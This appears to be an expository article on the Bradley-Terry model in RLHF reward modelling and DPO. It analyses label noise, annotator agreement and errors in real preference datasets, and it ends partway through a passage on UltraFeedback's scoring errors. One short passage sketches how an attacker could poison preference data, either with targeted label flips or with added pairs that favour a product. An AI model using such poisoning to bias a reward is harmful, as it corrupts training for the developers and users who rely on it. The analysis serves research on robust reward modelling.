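# The Bradley-Terry model in reward modelling and its vulnerability to corrupted comparisons

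## How pairwise comparisons become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers, then marks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these comparisons to fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single number, called its reward. They then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how people choose, usually the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards.

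Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became widely known with ChatGPT, but the method is older. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked contractors to compare one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They used comparisons because people found them easier to give than scores in some domains, and the comparisons were just as useful for training. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it between instruction tuning, which teaches a model the format of question and answer, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Comparisons are used to teach qualities that are hard to check or quantify, such as style.

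### The formula and where it came from

In its oldest form the Bradley-Terry model gives each item a positive strength s, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of the two strengths:

P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Strengths have to stay positive, which is awkward for a network whose output can be any number, so one writes s = exp(r) and works with the reward r. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) then gives

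P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function. Only the difference matters. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, 2 gives 0.88 and 4 gives 0.98. Each further unit multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, so the probability creeps towards 1 without reaching it.

The underlying idea first appeared in psychology, in L. L. Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which considers an observer comparing specimens of handwriting. The observer's reaction to a specimen, which Thurstone called a "discriminal process", varies from one occasion to the next, so he sometimes prefers the specimen he would usually rank lower. If the variation follows a bell curve, the probability of a preference is a probit function of the difference in quality. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*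 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the logistic version to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered independently in 1952. The same paper reports that the probit and logistic versions usually give very similar fits. Bradley's later review, *Paired Comparisons*, names food technology, marketing research and sport as the most notable applications.

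Duncan Luce showed in 1959 that the formula follows from a more basic assumption about choice. His choice axiom holds that the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on which other options are available. Suppose that people choosing from a long menu take A 30% of the time and B 10% of the time. If all the other options are removed, the axiom requires that people still choose A three times as often as B, so A gets 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the shares from the long menu as the strengths.

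### From labelled pairs to a loss

Take a list of n comparisons. Each holds a prompt, the answer that the annotator preferred and the answer that the annotator rejected. For comparison i, let the reward gap zᵢ be the reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of the label that the annotator actually gave is σ(zᵢ). If the labels are independent of one another, the probability of the whole list is the product

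σ(z₁) × σ(z₂) × … × σ(zₙ)

This is the likelihood, and maximum likelihood means choosing the rewards that make it as large as possible. Products of thousands of small numbers are hard to work with, so one takes the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and leaves the best rewards where they were. Reversing the sign makes it a quantity to minimise:

−log σ(z₁) − log σ(z₂) − … − log σ(zₙ)

Since σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), each term equals log(1 + exp(−z)), the logistic loss of a single comparison. Lambert warns against averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm, because maximising the average probability of the labels is a different objective.

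Suppose the current rewards for three comparisons give gaps of 2, 1 and −1 between the preferred and rejected answers, so the network scores the rejected answer higher on the third pair. The three labels have probabilities of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.27, and their product is 0.17. The corresponding losses are 0.13, 0.31 and 1.31. The third pair accounts for three quarters of the total loss, whether the network or the annotator is wrong about it. Training then uses the gradient of the total loss to adjust the network's weights, which widens gaps that are too small for their labels.

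Fitting the Bradley-Terry model is a form of logistic regression. If the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the reward gap between two answers is the same weighted sum applied to the difference in their features. Fitting the weights is then an ordinary logistic regression on those differences, with no intercept. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes reward-model training in these terms, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the formula with the binary logit model that economists use for consumer choice. In a real reward model, the features are a language model's internal activations, which a small linear layer turns into one number. Training adjusts the whole network, so the regression is no longer linear, but the loss is the same. Statistical findings about mislabelled outcomes in logistic regression are therefore a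 fair guide to how wrong labels affect reward models.

Reward modelling has far fewer comparisons per item than the public "arenas" that rank chatbots, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out. One arena had 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per chatbot. In reward modelling, an answer typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers come with N/2 comparisons. That is too few to estimate a separate reward for each answer, which takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. The fit works because the network gives similar rewards to answers with similar features. A wrong label therefore also affects the rewards of answers that no annotator has seen.

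The labels are not always independent. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons, so one poor ranking can put dozens of related labels into the data. When the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They solved this by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together.

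### What the comparisons leave open

The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward does not change it. Rewards of 5 and 3, for example, fit a comparison exactly as well as rewards of 1 and −1. Rewards are therefore identifiable only up to an additive constant. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual remedies, such as requiring all the scores to sum to zero. With language models, both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt without changing the likelihood. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their finished reward model so that answers written by their annotators scored zero on average.

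The comparisons do constrain the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raises the predicted probability that annotators prefer the higher-reward response from 0.73 to 0.88, which can be checked against their choices. The scale therefore depends on how consistently annotators choose, and anything that makes their labels look less consistent will change the size of the fitted gaps.

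### From the reward to the language model

In the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, the reward model takes the annotators' place. The language model, now called the policy, samples an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The objective subtracts a penalty, β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the policy and a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference, partly because the reward model is accurate only on answers like the ones it learned from. Ouyang and colleagues fitted their reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Annotators preferred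 the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is evidence that training on a learned reward works. However, any error in the reward becomes an error in the policy's objective, and no annotator checks the answers during this stage.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution: the best policy π gives an answer y the probability π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where π₀ is the reference policy and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

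r(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z

Z is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. It is one of the constants that comparisons cannot determine, and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The reward gap becomes

z = β log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))

and DPO minimises log(1 + exp(−z)) directly over the weights of the language model. With β at 0.1, a policy that has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other has a gap of only 0.14. To reach a gap of 2, the ratio of the two probabilities must shift by a factor of nearly 500 million. (This is less extreme than it sounds, since the probability of a long answer is a product over hundreds of words.) The loss as a function of z is identical in the two methods, so whatever a wrong label does to that loss, it does in both. They differ in what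 moves in response: a score in one case, the language model's own probabilities in the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* draws a similar conclusion about annotators who disagree, observing that DPO inherits the aggregation problem because it still has no theory of whose preferences count.

### Four things that go by the name of noise

Writers on reward modelling use the word "noise" for at least four different things, and they do different damage.

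Thurstone had in mind variation that comes from honest uncertainty. When two answers are almost equally good, with a reward gap of 0.5, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 38% of labels will favour the slightly worse one. These labels are not mistakes, and the fit depends on them because the rate of disagreement shows how large the gap is. If annotators always preferred A to B, maximum likelihood would drive the gap towards infinity. Hamilton and colleagues give the general condition for finite strengths, which is that for every division of the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other.

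Under uniform flips, every label has the same probability ε of being the reverse of what an honest and attentive annotator would have given. Accidental clicks come close to this. A flip rate of 10% has no effect on a pair with a gap of 0, where the labels are already split evenly, but on a pair with a gap of 4 it cuts the share of labels for the better answer from 98% to 89%. The standard formula doesn't allow for such errors on easy pairs, which is why Christiano and colleagues modified it to include a 10% chance of a random response.

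Honest uncertainty and uniform flips can produce the same agreement rate, so that rate alone is not enough to distinguish a hard task from careless work. Ouyang and colleagues report that their annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every pair had a reward gap of about 1.7, each annotator would independently pick the better answer 84% of the time, and two annotators would agree on 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%, of pairs. They would agree equally often if every pair had an obvious winner and each annotator independently picked the wrong answer by mistake on 16% of pairs.

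Some flips depend on the pair or on the annotator. An annotator who cannot follow a proof may reliably choose the more confident of two proofs, and a tired one may choose the longer answer. These flips are concentrated on particular pairs and err in the same direction, so collecting more labels from the same people repeats the error. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, notes that the standard loss assumes a teacher whose errors are random in the way the Bradley-Terry model describes, whereas the type and degree of a real teacher's systematic bias are generally unknown. An annotator who really does prefer short answers is reporting correctly, so those labels are not flips. The problem in that case is using one reward to represent several people's preferences.

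An outsider might deliberately corrupt the data to change the reward, but ordinary annotators can have a motive too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that when groups disagree, fitting one reward to everybody can give people a reason to report strategically. Someone trying to change the reward will pick the pairs where a flipped label moves it furthest, rather than flipping labels at random. Flips concentrated on particular pairs are called targeted flips, whether they come from malice or systematic error. An attacker who can also add comparisons can change the comparison distribution, which is how often annotators see each pair of answers. Fang and colleagues note that statistical analyses of the model commonly assume that the choice of what to compare does not depend on how good the items are. An attacker can break that assumption without any false labels, for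 instance by adding hundreds of pairs in which the better answer, correctly labelled as better, always mentions a certain product.

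## What the model assumes about annotators

The logistic loss has no separate term for mistakes, so how much damage a wrong label does depends on what the Bradley-Terry model assumes about annotators. Sun and colleagues make those assumptions explicit by deriving the formula from a simple model of an annotator. Every answer has a fixed true reward. The annotator perceives that reward plus a personal error, and picks whichever answer seems better. If the difference between the two errors follows a standard logistic distribution and is drawn afresh for every comparison, the chance of preferring A to B is σ(r(A) − r(B)). *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the same formula from a more general model, in which each answer has a distribution of possible scores. That derivation also requires the score differences to be logistic, with a scale of 1.

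### The assumptions one at a time

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single number, so the preferences it predicts cannot go round in a circle. Human preferences sometimes do, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, because different qualities decide different comparisons. People might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its brevity. Suppose each of these preferences holds 70% of the time and each pair comes up equally often. The best-fitting rewards are then all equal, and the model predicts 50% for every pair. The rewards would be the same if everybody had clicked at random, even though nobody in this example made a mistake.

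The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability of a label depends only on the gap between the two answers' rewards. If the gap is 2, annotators should choose the worse answer 12% of the time, whether the answers are jokes or proofs, and whether both are excellent or both are terrible. If annotators make more mistakes on proofs, maximum likelihood can account for this only by shrinking the gaps between proofs, which makes the rewards for good and bad proofs too similar. The gap between A and C must also equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, so a wrong label on one pair can change the predictions for pairs that no annotator has compared.

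The logistic curve and Thurstone's probit curve are the two standard choices for how the chance of a wrong label depends on the reward gap. Under both, the chance falls towards 0 as the gap grows, but it falls more slowly under the logistic. When the probit curve is scaled to match the logistic at moderate gaps, the chance of a wrong label at a gap of 6 is about 0.02%, against 0.25% for the logistic.

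The model assumes that labels are independent of one another. If ten annotators each independently judge a pair with a score gap of 2, the chance that all ten pick the worse answer is about 6 in 10 billion. If they all follow the same badly worded instruction, that one mistake can make all ten pick the worse answer. The likelihood multiplies the ten probabilities in both cases, so it counts ten copies of one mistake as ten separate pieces of evidence.

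The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all annotators share one reward function. If half of them always prefer A and the other half always prefer B, the labels split evenly, just as they would if everyone were indifferent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise labels alone are not enough to identify the mix of preferences among annotators, which requires rankings of three or more answers. An honest label from someone in a minority therefore looks the same as a mistake by someone in the majority.

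The model also assumes that all annotators are equally careful. Their care can be written as a number c that multiplies the reward gap, so the chance of a correct label is σ(c × gap). At c = 0 the annotator is guessing, and as c grows the labels approach perfect accuracy. An annotator with c = 0.5 who faces a gap of 4 is as likely to be correct as one with c = 1 who faces a gap of 2, so one cannot tell from the labels whether the annotators were careful or the rewards were far apart. Sun and colleagues calculate that if rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, annotators with c = 1 label 67.5% of pairs correctly. Doubling either c or the standard deviation of the rewards raises this to 77.8%.

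When some annotators are more careful than others, their pooled labels no longer follow a logistic curve. Suppose 90% of labels come from people who behave as the Bradley-Terry model describes and 10% come from people who click at random. The chance that a label favors the better answer is 0.9σ(z) + 0.05, where z is the better answer's reward minus the other's. This chance never rises above 95%, however large z is.

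### Mistakes on obvious pairs

The assumption that matters most for the effect of wrong labels is that the chance of an error approaches zero as the gap between the two answers' scores grows. The table gives the chance that an annotator picks the worse answer under the plain model and under the version in which 10% of clicks are random.

| Reward gap | Plain Bradley-Terry | With 10% random responses |
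|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 29% |
| 2 | 12% | 16% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 5.2% |

The two columns are close for difficult pairs and differ by a factor of about 20 at a gap of 6. Under the plain model, a wrong label on an obvious pair is strong evidence that the pair was not obvious. Suppose the gap could be either 1 or 6. A single label for the worse answer is 109 times as likely if the gap is 1. A label for the better answer favours a gap of 6 by a factor of only 1.36, since that label is likely in both cases. It therefore takes about 15 correct labels to cancel one wrong one. With 10% random responses, the wrong label favours a gap of 1 by a factor of only 5.6, and six correct labels cancel it. Most preference datasets have far fewer than 15 labels per pair, so any correction has to come from other pairs with similar answers.

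Christiano and colleagues saw this problem, which is why they allowed for a 10% chance of a uniformly random response. They reasoned that people have a constant probability of making an error, which does not fall to 0 when the difference in reward becomes extreme. Their contractors spent only three to five seconds on an average query, so occasional slips are no surprise. They describe the change only in words, but as a formula it is

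P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + 0.05

Half of the random responses happen to be right, so the error floor is 5%, and the formula is identical to a uniform flip rate of 5%. (In *B-Pref*, one of the simulated annotators reverses 10% of labels whatever the gap, which is twice this floor, while the reward model still uses the plain formula.)

Researchers who study perception make the same correction. Their lapse rate is the share of trials on which an observer isn't paying attention. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* notes that inattentive observers sometimes respond incorrectly even on easy trials, and *Psychophysical measurements in children* explains that accuracy levels off at 97.5% when the lapse rate is 5%. Some researchers estimate the lapse rate together with the rest of the psychometric curve, because a few lapses can otherwise severely distort the curve's threshold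 and slope. The slope corresponds to the scale of the rewards in a Bradley-Terry model.

There is little evidence for the figure of 10%. Christiano and colleagues report that the change helped in early experiments, but they did not include it among the components they removed one at a time to see what each contributed. They also never explain how they chose the number, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) points out.

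Knox and colleagues estimated the rate of random responses from data instead. They collected 1,812 preferences between short routes of a delivery vehicle on a grid, and found that allowing for random responses did not improve predictions, since the average loss on held-out preferences was 0.620 with or without it. However, they had already excluded 35 of the 85 people who passed a comprehension test, because each had at least once preferred driving into a sheep to not doing so. These are the people whose mistakes an error floor is meant to describe. The experiment is good evidence that a floor adds little after such strict filtering. It is also evidence that mistakes on obvious pairs are common, since 41% of those who passed the test made at least one.

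Later work on language models seems mostly to have dropped the floor. Sun and colleagues describe InstructGPT, DPO and earlier work on summarisation as applying the Bradley-Terry model directly, and the DPO loss has no floor. The standard loss in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a paper on preference data in which annotators also mark how strongly they prefer an answer, has no floor either. When the reward model scores the rejected answer 3 points higher than the chosen one, that loss is log(1 + exp(3)), or about 3.05. With the floor of Christiano and colleagues, it would be about 2.38.

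*HelpSteer2-Preference* also tests a loss that does the opposite, giving the strongest preferences three times the weight of slight ones. The rationale is that annotators make more errors when the preference is slight. That is plausible, and it is compatible with an error floor, since errors are still more frequent on close pairs. But annotators also make some mistakes on obvious pairs, and this loss triples the weight of those mistakes. If an annotator accidentally marks the worse answer as much better, and the reward model correctly scores it 3 points lower, the weighting raises the loss from 3.05 to 9.15.

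### When comparisons fit the model at all

Some collections of comparisons do not match any set of rewards. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out which ones do. For each pair of answers to a prompt, they consider how often the data record A beating B and how often B beating A. The data fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly if and only if one can assign every answer a positive number h such that, for every pair in the data,

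(frequency of A beating B) / (frequency of B beating A) = h(A) / h(B)

The h values are the strengths from the oldest form of the model. This condition forces odds to multiply, so if the odds are 20 to 1 for A over B and 20 to 1 for B over C, they must be 400 to 1 for A over C.

A small flip rate is enough to break the condition. If 5% of all labels in that example flip at random, the odds for A over B and for B over C both fall from 20 to about 9.8. Their product is about 95, but the odds for A over C are now about 18. No set of rewards can reproduce all three figures. So uniform flips produce data that the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent, even if honest annotators follow the model perfectly. Pukdee and colleagues show that with enough data, the fit converges to the Bradley-Terry model that is closest in a precise sense.

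They also give a condition that is easier to compare with how developers build datasets. Suppose that, for a given prompt, winning answers come from one distribution, p₊, and losing answers come independently from another, p₋. The chance of recording A over B is p₊(A) × p₋(B), and the chance of the reverse is p₊(B) × p₋(A). Dividing the first by the second gives

(p₊(A) / p₋(A)) / (p₊(B) / p₋(B))

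This has the required form, with h = p₊ / p₋. The data therefore fit the model, and an answer's reward is log(p₊ / p₋), which measures how much more often the answer appears among the winners than the losers.

This expression shows why a flip changes the reward more for an answer that nearly always wins. Suppose a kind of answer has won 100 comparisons and lost 1. Its reward is log 100, or 4.6. Flipping one win makes the record 99 to 2, and the reward drops to 3.9. For a kind of answer that has won 50 and lost 50, the same flip moves the reward only from 0 to −0.04.

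Developers can guarantee independence by taking the good answers from one system and the bad answers from another. Independence fails when someone writes the good answer by editing the bad one, because each winner then depends on its loser. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong for such data. Independence guarantees that the data fit the model, but data can also fit without it, so dependence is only a reason to suspect a misfit. The theorem's converse shows only that if data fit the model, some other, independent dataset would have the same preferences. Pukdee and colleagues add that testing for independence may be difficult in high-dimensional data, such as real text.

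### Comparing two good answers through a bad one

The model also makes predictions about pairs that nobody has compared. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show that these predictions can be extremely sensitive when preferences are strong. In their example, annotators compare answer i with answer k, and k with j, but never i with j. Answer k is bad, and beats j only 2% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

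odds(i over j) = odds(i over k) × odds(k over j)

The odds of k over j are 0.02 / 0.98, or 1 to 49. If i beats k with probability 0.9999, the odds of i over k are 9,999 to 1. The product is 204 to 1, so i should beat j with probability 0.995. If i beats k with probability 0.9801, the odds are only about 49 to 1. The product is then almost exactly 1, and the probability that i beats j is 0.50. (The paper prints about 0.96 for the first case, but its own formula gives 0.995.)

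Out of 10,000 comparisons between i and k, the number of labels favouring k rises from 1 in the first case to 199 in the second. Flipping fewer than 2% of the labels turns a nearly certain preference for i over j into a coin toss. The reward gap between i and k falls from 9.2 to 3.9, even though annotators almost always choose i in both cases.

Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the problem arises for the logistic curve and for any other smooth, symmetric curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the gap grows. For some preferences, a small change in one probability produces a change in another that is arbitrarily many times larger.

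It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Their formula implies that the prediction for i and j moves more than twice as fast as the probability for i and k in 7% of all possible combinations of the two known probabilities, and more than ten times as fast in only 0.3%. The sensitive combinations are those in which k loses heavily to both other answers or beats both heavily, so a dataset that pairs many good answers with obviously bad ones will contain more of them than these percentages suggest.

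Xu and Kankanhalli also tested the idea on a language model, using DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, one animal beat a second in 99% of labels, and the second beat the third in a share of labels that they varied from 0% to 100%. No label compared the first animal with the third. The trained model's preferences jumped from near 0 to near 1 after fairly small changes in the data, but some of the jumps came outside the regions where the theory predicts them. Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute this to the model's existing biases and difficulties in training. A reward model trained on real data also learns about i and j from many similar answers, which should dampen the effect.

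### Whether a correct ordering is enough

Someone who accepts all of this can still defend the Bradley-Terry model as a useful approximation. Sun and colleagues prove that if annotators behave as the model describes, and pairs in which one answer is almost certain to be preferred are rare, the rewards learned by a suitable neural network approach the true ones, up to a constant, as the number of comparisons grows. The error bound gets worse as preference probabilities approach 0 or 1, so they advise comparing answers that are relatively close in reward. An error of 0.1 percentage points in a predicted probability changes the estimated reward gap by 0.004 if the two answers are equally good, but by at least 0.3 if the gap is 6.

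*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun et al., ICLR 2025) argues that a reward model does not need correct probabilities. In best-of-N sampling, a common use of reward models, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Any transformation of the rewards that preserves their order leaves that choice unchanged. The paper therefore replaces the logistic curve with a much weaker assumption, that annotators label every pair correctly at least half the time and do better as the difference in quality between the two answers grows. Labels with a 5% error floor satisfy this assumption, as do labels with any uniform flip rate below 50%, because the better answer still gets the majority.

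The guarantee that Sun and colleagues derive from this assumption is weak, because it requires the reward model to agree with nearly all of the annotators' labels. Even with the most favourable constants, the reward model must agree with about 99.6% of labels before the bound guarantees that it orders 75% of pairs correctly. If labels are as inconsistent as InstructGPT's, no reward model can agree with more than about 84% of them. This is a worst-case bound, so the ordering may be much better in practice. Sun and colleagues also ran experiments with simulated annotators who mislabelled between 5% and 38% of pairs. But those annotators were correct with probability σ(c × gap), so their errors also became rare on obvious pairs, and the experiments provide little evidence about an error floor.

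Sun and colleagues make their argument for settings such as sampling-based optimisation, where only the ranking of answers matters. In reinforcement learning with a Kullback-Leibler penalty, the size of the reward gap matters too, because the best policy weights answers by exp(r/β). If β = 1 and two answers start out equally likely, a gap of 3 makes the better answer 20 times as likely as the other, while a gap of 1 makes it only 2.7 times as likely. Wrong labels that shrink the gap from 3 to 1 therefore change the policy a great deal, even though they leave the ordering intact.

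The assumption that annotators are right at least half the time can also fail, for instance when most of them choose the more confidently written of two proofs. A reward model that recovers the majority's ordering perfectly will then reward a wrong proof written confidently more than a correct one written hesitantly.

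## How real preference labels go wrong

Preference datasets rarely come with correct answers, so researchers can't simply count the flipped labels. They usually measure the agreement rate instead, which is the share of pairs on which two people choose the same answer. Random choices would give a rate of 50%. Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a rate of about 63% between researchers and annotators for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. The rate among InstructGPT's annotators was 73%.

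### What an agreement rate can show

If each annotator independently gives the majority answer with probability q, two annotators agree when both give it or when neither does:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 63% implies a q of about 0.75, compared with the 0.84 calculated earlier for InstructGPT. On this reading, about a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF go against the majority. Wu infers noise of only 10% to 15% from the same 63%, but that much noise would produce agreement of about 75% to 82%. The lower estimate is correct only if the researchers were less accurate than the annotators, choosing the better answer 66% to 69% of the time.

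The formula treats all pairs as equally difficult. Agreement would also be 63% if annotators were unanimous on 26% of pairs and evenly split on the other 74%, but then only 63% of labels would match the majority answer. In general, the average share of labels that match the majority lies between the agreement rate and the formula's q, which means 63% to 75% for HH-RLHF and 73% to 84% for InstructGPT.

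These agreement rates are not flip rates, because annotators can disagree through honest uncertainty or differences in taste as well as by mistake. If every pair had a reward gap of 1.1, all the dissenting labels in HH-RLHF could have arisen without any mistakes. Agreement rates also don't reveal mistakes that every annotator makes.

A high agreement rate can even be worthless. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. One approved all 200 and the other approved 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. But Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0, because someone who approved every pair without reading it would have agreed with the second annotator just as often. Comparisons are less prone to this problem if the better answer is equally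 likely to appear first or second. Chance agreement is then 50%, and an agreement rate of 63% corresponds to a kappa of 0.26.

### Whether people repeat their own choices

When the same person judges a comparison twice, differences between people can't explain a changed answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how much chatbots should draw on their memory of a user, had 10 participants judge 75 comparisons again after three days. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. By the formula above, people who give their usual answer 80% of the time would be expected to repeat their choice at this rate.

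Participants repeated 73.9% of the choices they had marked as "much better" and 58.6% of those they had marked as "slightly better". This difference fits the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts more reversals on close pairs. But 73.9% corresponds to a reward gap of only about 1.7, which is small for pairs in which one answer is supposedly much better. The sample is also small, and even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the margin of error would run from about 57% to 77%. Some participants may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

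Wu's own experiment produced a more striking result, but one that is harder to interpret. It used a method from psychology called choice blindness, in which the experimenter secretly swaps what a person has chosen and checks whether they notice. Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 comparisons from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, a new page showed the chosen answer and asked the participant to justify it in writing. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer, with a heading that called it the participant's choice. Participants did not report the swap in 91% of the 200 swapped trials (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

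The swap came after the choice, so the 91% figure does not measure labelling errors. An ordinary labelling system would have stored the original clicks. The justifications also suggest that participants were less thoroughly fooled than the 91% implies. In 42 trials they defended the swapped answer using details found only in it. In 69 they gave reasons that matched the answer they had originally chosen, and in 71 they wrote something too vague to attribute to either. Wu's page also made the swap hard to spot, because it showed one answer with no label and nothing to compare it with.

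The experiment suggests that many preferences between chatbot answers are weak enough for people to abandon without noticing. Wu's participants matched the dataset's own labels only 56.1% of the time. If three quarters of those labels are right, the participants picked the better answer about 62% of the time. In practice, showing annotators their recorded choices and asking them to explain them is a poor way to catch labels that a software error has reversed.

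Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for unstable ratings in two existing datasets where people scored text from 0 to 100. One annotator rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a routine greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. These are extreme cases; across 281 observations of prompts that differed only in wording, 70.8% of the ratings were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart.

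When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so their errors did not cancel out. The filtered verdicts could still be wrong, because the filter may partly favour severe raters. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model.

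The 18.6% figure also can't be applied to comparisons, because people use rating scales differently, a problem that comparisons avoid. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgements, some raters gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time and others 81% of the time. The experts also agreed more when they compared two items than when they rated them individually. Correlations between individual annotators and the consensus ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings.

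### Whose labels they are

The labels also depend on whom the developer hires. MultiPref, a public dataset, contains 10,461 comparisons, each with labels from two crowdworkers and two screened experts, who could also call a tie. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) uses it to measure how much the two groups differ. The main analysis covers only the 2,885 comparisons on which the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too, because split votes need an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. In the full dataset, the share with opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for split votes.

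Random error alone could produce a figure like 9.2%, so it is not enough to conclude that experts and crowdworkers want different things. If all four annotators independently picked the same better answer 82% of the time and never called a tie, the two groups would still name opposite winners on about 9% of the pairs where each group was unanimous. Annotators within the groups disagree often enough for this explanation, since the two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of all comparisons.

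Jha does report one sign of a real difference between the two groups. Three language models acting as judges all agreed more often with the crowdworkers' majority than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Two equally careful groups with the same standards should not differ in this way, so the experts might have had different standards or been less consistent.

Another of Jha's results fits poorly with the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts less disagreement when one answer is much better. The two groups' majority labels differed on 48% of comparisons between models of similar overall quality and on 51% of comparisons between models far apart in quality. This is weak evidence, because a good model sometimes gives a bad answer and the figures depend on how Jha resolved split votes.

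The rankings of the six chatbots in MultiPref were the same whichever group supplied the labels. Jha warns against being reassured by this, since reward-model training uses individual labels and not just each chatbot's average. That worry is reasonable, but Jha did not test it. A reward model also averages over many similar pairs, so random reversals should partly cancel there too, although reversals that consistently favour one kind of answer would not.

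### Failures in the process

A label can be wrong even when the judgement behind it is sound. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) describes UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset in which GPT-4 scored about 256,000 answers to 64,000 prompts. Developers turn the scores into comparisons by treating the higher-scoring of two answers as preferred. Staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, were browsing the top-rated answers when they noticed that some looked terrible. These answers had the maximum overall score of 10, even though GPT-4's written critiques of them were highly negative. Argilla's staff narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples.

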